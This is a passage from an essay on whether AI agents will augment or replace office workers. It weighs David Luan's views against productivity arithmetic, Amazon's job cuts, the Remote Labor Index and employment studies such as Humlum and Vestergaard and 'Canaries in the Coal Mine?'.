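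The best reply to Luan is that chat may last as one layer among several, as the command line did under Windows. His qualification, "chatbots in the way we think about them today", allows for this. If he meant only a text box, OpenAI's decision to add a canvas supports him. If he meant that people would stop instructing agents through conversation, the products of 2026 are evidence against him. The employee with the rejected expense report would probably still start by sending a message, and would want the canvas to fix the error once the agent had put breakfast in the wrong category.

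## Would teammates still replace workers?

An employee who fixes an expense report alongside an agent still has work to do, but that doesn't settle whether the company needs as many such employees. Luan has said much less about this.

### Luan's defence

Luan gave his fullest answer after one of Latent Space's hosts described "services as software". In this model, customers buy finished work done by software, whereas ordinary business software helps a person do the work. Luan rejected that framing with his account of excited workers who kept their jobs as supervisors.

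This is a vendor's report about its own customers, and it leaves out anyone who no longer had the job. Enthusiasm for a new product is also a poor predictor of how many people an employer will want two years later.

Later in the interview, the other host asked about humanoid robots and suggested a strategy of firing an entire warehouse workforce and putting robots in. Luan was sure that training a general model for robots would work. But he said it sounded like "a more zero sum job replacement play" than helping people do knowledge work, and he was less excited about it.

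He didn't say why offices should be different. Perhaps he thought that a company can nearly always use more analysis, whereas a warehouse has only so many boxes to move. That is true of some office work, but less so of the dull workflows he set out to automate. For example, a hospital that hires 40 nurses has only 40 to register, even if registration becomes cheaper. Luan's next employer, Amazon, plans to replace half a million jobs with robots, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, a June 2026 interview with Matt Garman.

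Luan estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people in the world with the budget for training a frontier model. Heath asked whether this small group of Luan's fellow researchers was building its own replacement, so that labs would eventually need only a few people to direct the models. Luan answered that the field would "definitely" expand, but that the number of jobs at the best-funded labs would be "somewhat capped". Everything one researcher does to a model affects the others' work, so a lab wants ten of the best people rather than 100 average ones.

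That explains why the teams are small, but it doesn't address whether models will do the research. If anything, it adds to the worry, because a lab that can't make good use of more people has a good reason to use models instead.

Other writers have raised the general worry, both before Luan and since. Luan mentioned a New York Times piece on agents by Cade Metz, probably *How 'A.I. Agents' That Roam the Internet Could One Day Replace Workers* (2023). According to the extract that OODA Loop published, many researchers expect that agents could in time automate "almost any white-collar job". Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025) reported that the prospect of agents doing the work of "expensive humans" excited some companies and made many workers anxious. The New Yorker wrote that employees find chatbots convenient, but that effective agents "might replace the employees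 altogether".

These objections apply to agents in general. Luan's version leaves a person in charge, so the question is whether employers would also keep roughly as many workers.

### The same work with fewer clerks

Suppose ten clerks process a company's invoices, and with agents each clerk can handle four times as many. The company then needs 2.5 clerks if the number of invoices stays the same and five if it doubles, and all ten keep their jobs only if it quadruples.

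A fourfold gain is plausible. In the earlier example of 100 invoices, an agent with 95% reliability cut the work from 1,000 minutes to 250, even with the clerk checking every run. Luan told Latent Space that supervisors "get way, way more stuff done". Even if that is true of every clerk who stays, the same gain can be the reason the other seven or eight lose their jobs.

The best reply is that the volume of work often rises when the work gets cheaper or faster. Garman, who runs AWS, told Platformer about a large insurer with a backlog of 60 to 90 days of claims. Agents let it process claims much faster, and customers started coming to it because it paid out sooner. But people don't have more car accidents because insurers pay promptly, so at least some of the new business presumably came from rival insurers, along with the work their clerks used to do.

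The reply is stronger where work is going undone. One of the Latent Space hosts mentioned a company that makes agents for security operations centres, which watch a firm's network for attacks. Employers couldn't find enough analysts to hire, so an agent that does some of this work needn't displace anybody.

Casey Newton, who interviewed Garman, offered two opposing precedents. Spreadsheets are said to have eliminated about 400,000 bookkeeping clerks' jobs and created 600,000 for accountants, because people wanted more analysis once calculation became cheap. Word processors left whole pools of typists looking for other work. Newton asked how many of today's occupations have a job "right next door" that people could move into. Garman said he didn't know, but that whenever he had looked into it, he had found Amazon hiring more. Even in the spreadsheet example, the clerks who lost their jobs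 were not necessarily the people who became accountants.

The labour an agent saves is also easy to overstate. Fortune (2025) described a pilot at the consulting firm McKinsey in which an agent read project proposals from potential clients, estimated the staff, time and budget, and suggested which consultants to send. A person still had to check the result. The average time to scope a project fell from 20 days to two. If those were days of work, one person can now do what ten did, but if proposals spent most of that time waiting in somebody's inbox, clients get a faster answer and staffing hardly changes.

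Programming offers some evidence on whether output grows as fast as productivity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). This is partly reassuring for programmers, because it suggests that something other than writing code was holding releases back, and people may still be needed for that. But downloads didn't rise to match the extra releases, which is less reassuring about demand. The researchers measured software rather than employment, and a company could respond to the same figures by hiring testers or by firing programmers.

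The company Every says that its staff use AI coding tools every day and that it has grown from four people to around 30 since the time of GPT-3. But a successful startup would probably have hired people anyway, so this shows only that a single company can automate a great deal and still grow.

### Fewer supervisors as agents improve

The fourfold gain assumes a particular level of reliability, and Luan's lab was working to raise it. The same invoice example gives the number of clerks a company would need for the work that ten used to do by hand:

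| Reliability | If clerks check every run | If failures always stop visibly |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 2.1 | 0.1 |

If the clerks check everything, the company needs at least two of them, however good the agent is. If failures are reliably obvious and the company stops checking, one clerk can do the work of 20 when the agent succeeds 95% of the time. Most of the remaining jobs therefore depend on the company not fully trusting its agents. Luan's successor, Bryan Silverthorn, wanted the lab to earn that trust.

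Adept's plans pointed toward replacing workers. Its 2023 scheme ranked software by how abstract an instruction it could handle, from "AI enabled employees" to an "AI Employee". The scheme was not a staffing plan, but over its course "employee" went from meaning a person to meaning a program.

Luan expected people to keep deciding what to do and why, but in some of his forecasts AI does part of that too. According to the key points published with *Exploring AI's Pace of Evolution, AGI's Future, and Data Dominance* (Calacanis, 2023), he thought agents might within five years act as something like an executive's chief of staff, suggesting what to do next and managing the executive's attention. In 2025 he told Heath that AI would eventually do "the actual intelligence and decision-making" in computing, though he was talking about how developers would build software, not who would run a company.

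He made a similar comparison in 20VC's *Why Foundation Model Performance is Not Diminishing But The Models Are Commoditising* (2024), an interview from the week before the Amazon deal. He contrasted agents with robotic process automation, older software that repeats a fixed series of steps. One Cerebral's *How AI agents will revolutionize work and creativity*, a newsletter summary of the interview, quotes him as saying that an agent plans at every step and is "much more like full self-driving". The passenger in a self-driving car still makes a real decision by choosing where to go, but a worker left with only that kind of decision would not have enough to do to fill a day.

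Agents have also improved quickly at finishing whole jobs alone. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

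This is closer to a test of replacement than most benchmarks, because nobody helps the agent. At a score of 41.3%, a client would still get an inferior result more often than not, and would have to check each one to find out, so the score doesn't mean that 41.3% of freelancers are redundant. The projects also come with a brief and a definite end, whereas an accounts clerk may spend the morning working out why a supplier has stopped answering the phone. And because the index tests agents working without people, it can't measure how much better a freelancer would do with an agent's help.

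Another reply is that companies adopt automation slowly. The economist Michael Webb told the careers podcast 80,000 Hours about a company that took 90 years to fully adopt full automation after it was invented, even though the company had a monopoly and could do as it liked. If agents spread at anything like that pace, most of today's clerks will retire before agents replace them.

Garman's customers expect AI to spread much faster. He told Platformer that even slow-moving industries think they have perhaps 20 months to prepare for it, not 20 years. Computer use also removes a common cause of delay, the need to rebuild a company's software.

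### Who decides what happens to the time saved

Luan could choose what Adept promised its customers, but not how they used any staff time they saved. Employers make that decision, including his own, Amazon. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, emailed employees about generative AI and agents in June 2025, two months before Luan described his universal teammate to Heath. Fortune (2025) reported that Jassy expected Amazon to need fewer people in some current jobs and more in others. Jassy wrote that the net effect over time was hard to know, but that he expected efficiency gains to "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years.

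Luan told Heath about "a big push for internal adoption of agents within Amazon", with teams around the world keen to use his lab's technology in their operations. People in those teams could have welcomed the agents as teammates, and the agents could still have been part of the reason Jassy expected to employ fewer people.

Amazon then announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and about 16,000 more in January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026). It cut hundreds more jobs in October 2026, in teams including customer service, seller support and retail engineering, according to Bishop's *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (2026). On 1 December, Amazon confirmed fewer than 1,000 further cuts, in teams including books, Kindle and human resources.

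The cuts fit Jassy's forecast but don't show that agents took over the work. Amazon has not said AI directly caused the December round, and it had hired rapidly during the pandemic, as eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing* (2026) points out. Amazon also expects to spend about $200 billion on capital investment in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, so the cost of AI could be putting pressure on the payroll even if AI hasn't replaced any workers. The July layoffs in its AGI organisation, which Amazon attributed to a change of focus, are even weaker evidence of automation.

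Garman makes the best case that employers will choose to keep people. He called replacing junior employees with AI "one of the dumbest things I've ever heard", because they are cheap, are willing to learn new tools and have no bad habits. He told Platformer that Amazon was hiring 11,000 interns and new graduates in 2026. When Newton brought up an Amazon agent that interviews job candidates without a human, Garman said that recruiters would rather spend their time finding good people and looking after them, and that Amazon would "find other things for those folks to do".

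His figure for new hires is hard to weigh against the cuts, since interns usually leave after a few months and the figure doesn't account for other departures. His promise about recruiters is also hard to check. Six months later Amazon cut jobs in human resources, but it hasn't published a breakdown, so it's unclear whether those included recruiters. Other employers have made the opposite choice with similar tools. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI company Wabi, told Platformer that she was no longer hiring junior engineers.

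A developer has some influence over whether its agents replace workers, through what it sells. The 20VC show notes list Luan's disagreement with "selling the work" instead of the tool, which is much the same as services as software. A company that charges per processed invoice earns as much if its customer has no clerks, while one that charges for each clerk who uses its software loses money when the customer lets clerks go, so it has a reason to make clerks more valuable. This influence is limited, because a customer can still buy three licences where it once paid ten salaries, and Nova Act went to developers, who could schedule it to run unsupervised.

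### Effects on employment so far

The best-known favourable evidence predates agents. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and colleagues studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers with access to an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Legge (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the assistant helped them resolve 14% more issues per hour, and that novices and less skilled workers improved by 34%. They were also less likely to quit.

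This is the kind of augmentation Luan favours, since a person handled every conversation. But it raises the same staffing problem. If workers resolve 14% more issues per hour and customers have no more problems than before, 88 workers can do what 100 did. The study measured the workers' productivity but not how many of them the company went on to employ.

Studies of employment have given mixed results. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on either, and ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. Workers reported saving only about 3% of their time, so employers had little saved time to turn into job cuts.

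In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, even after they allowed for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, and the researchers did not see them where people mostly used it to augment their work.

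That last result gives some support to Luan's distinction, though other changes since 2022 could explain part of the decline. It also fits the worry about supervisors. A company that wants experienced people to check its agents can keep the ones it has and stop hiring beginners, so its office staff can shrink without anyone losing a job. Both studies mostly cover a period when workers were using chatbots, so neither can show what happens once an agent can process the invoices itself.
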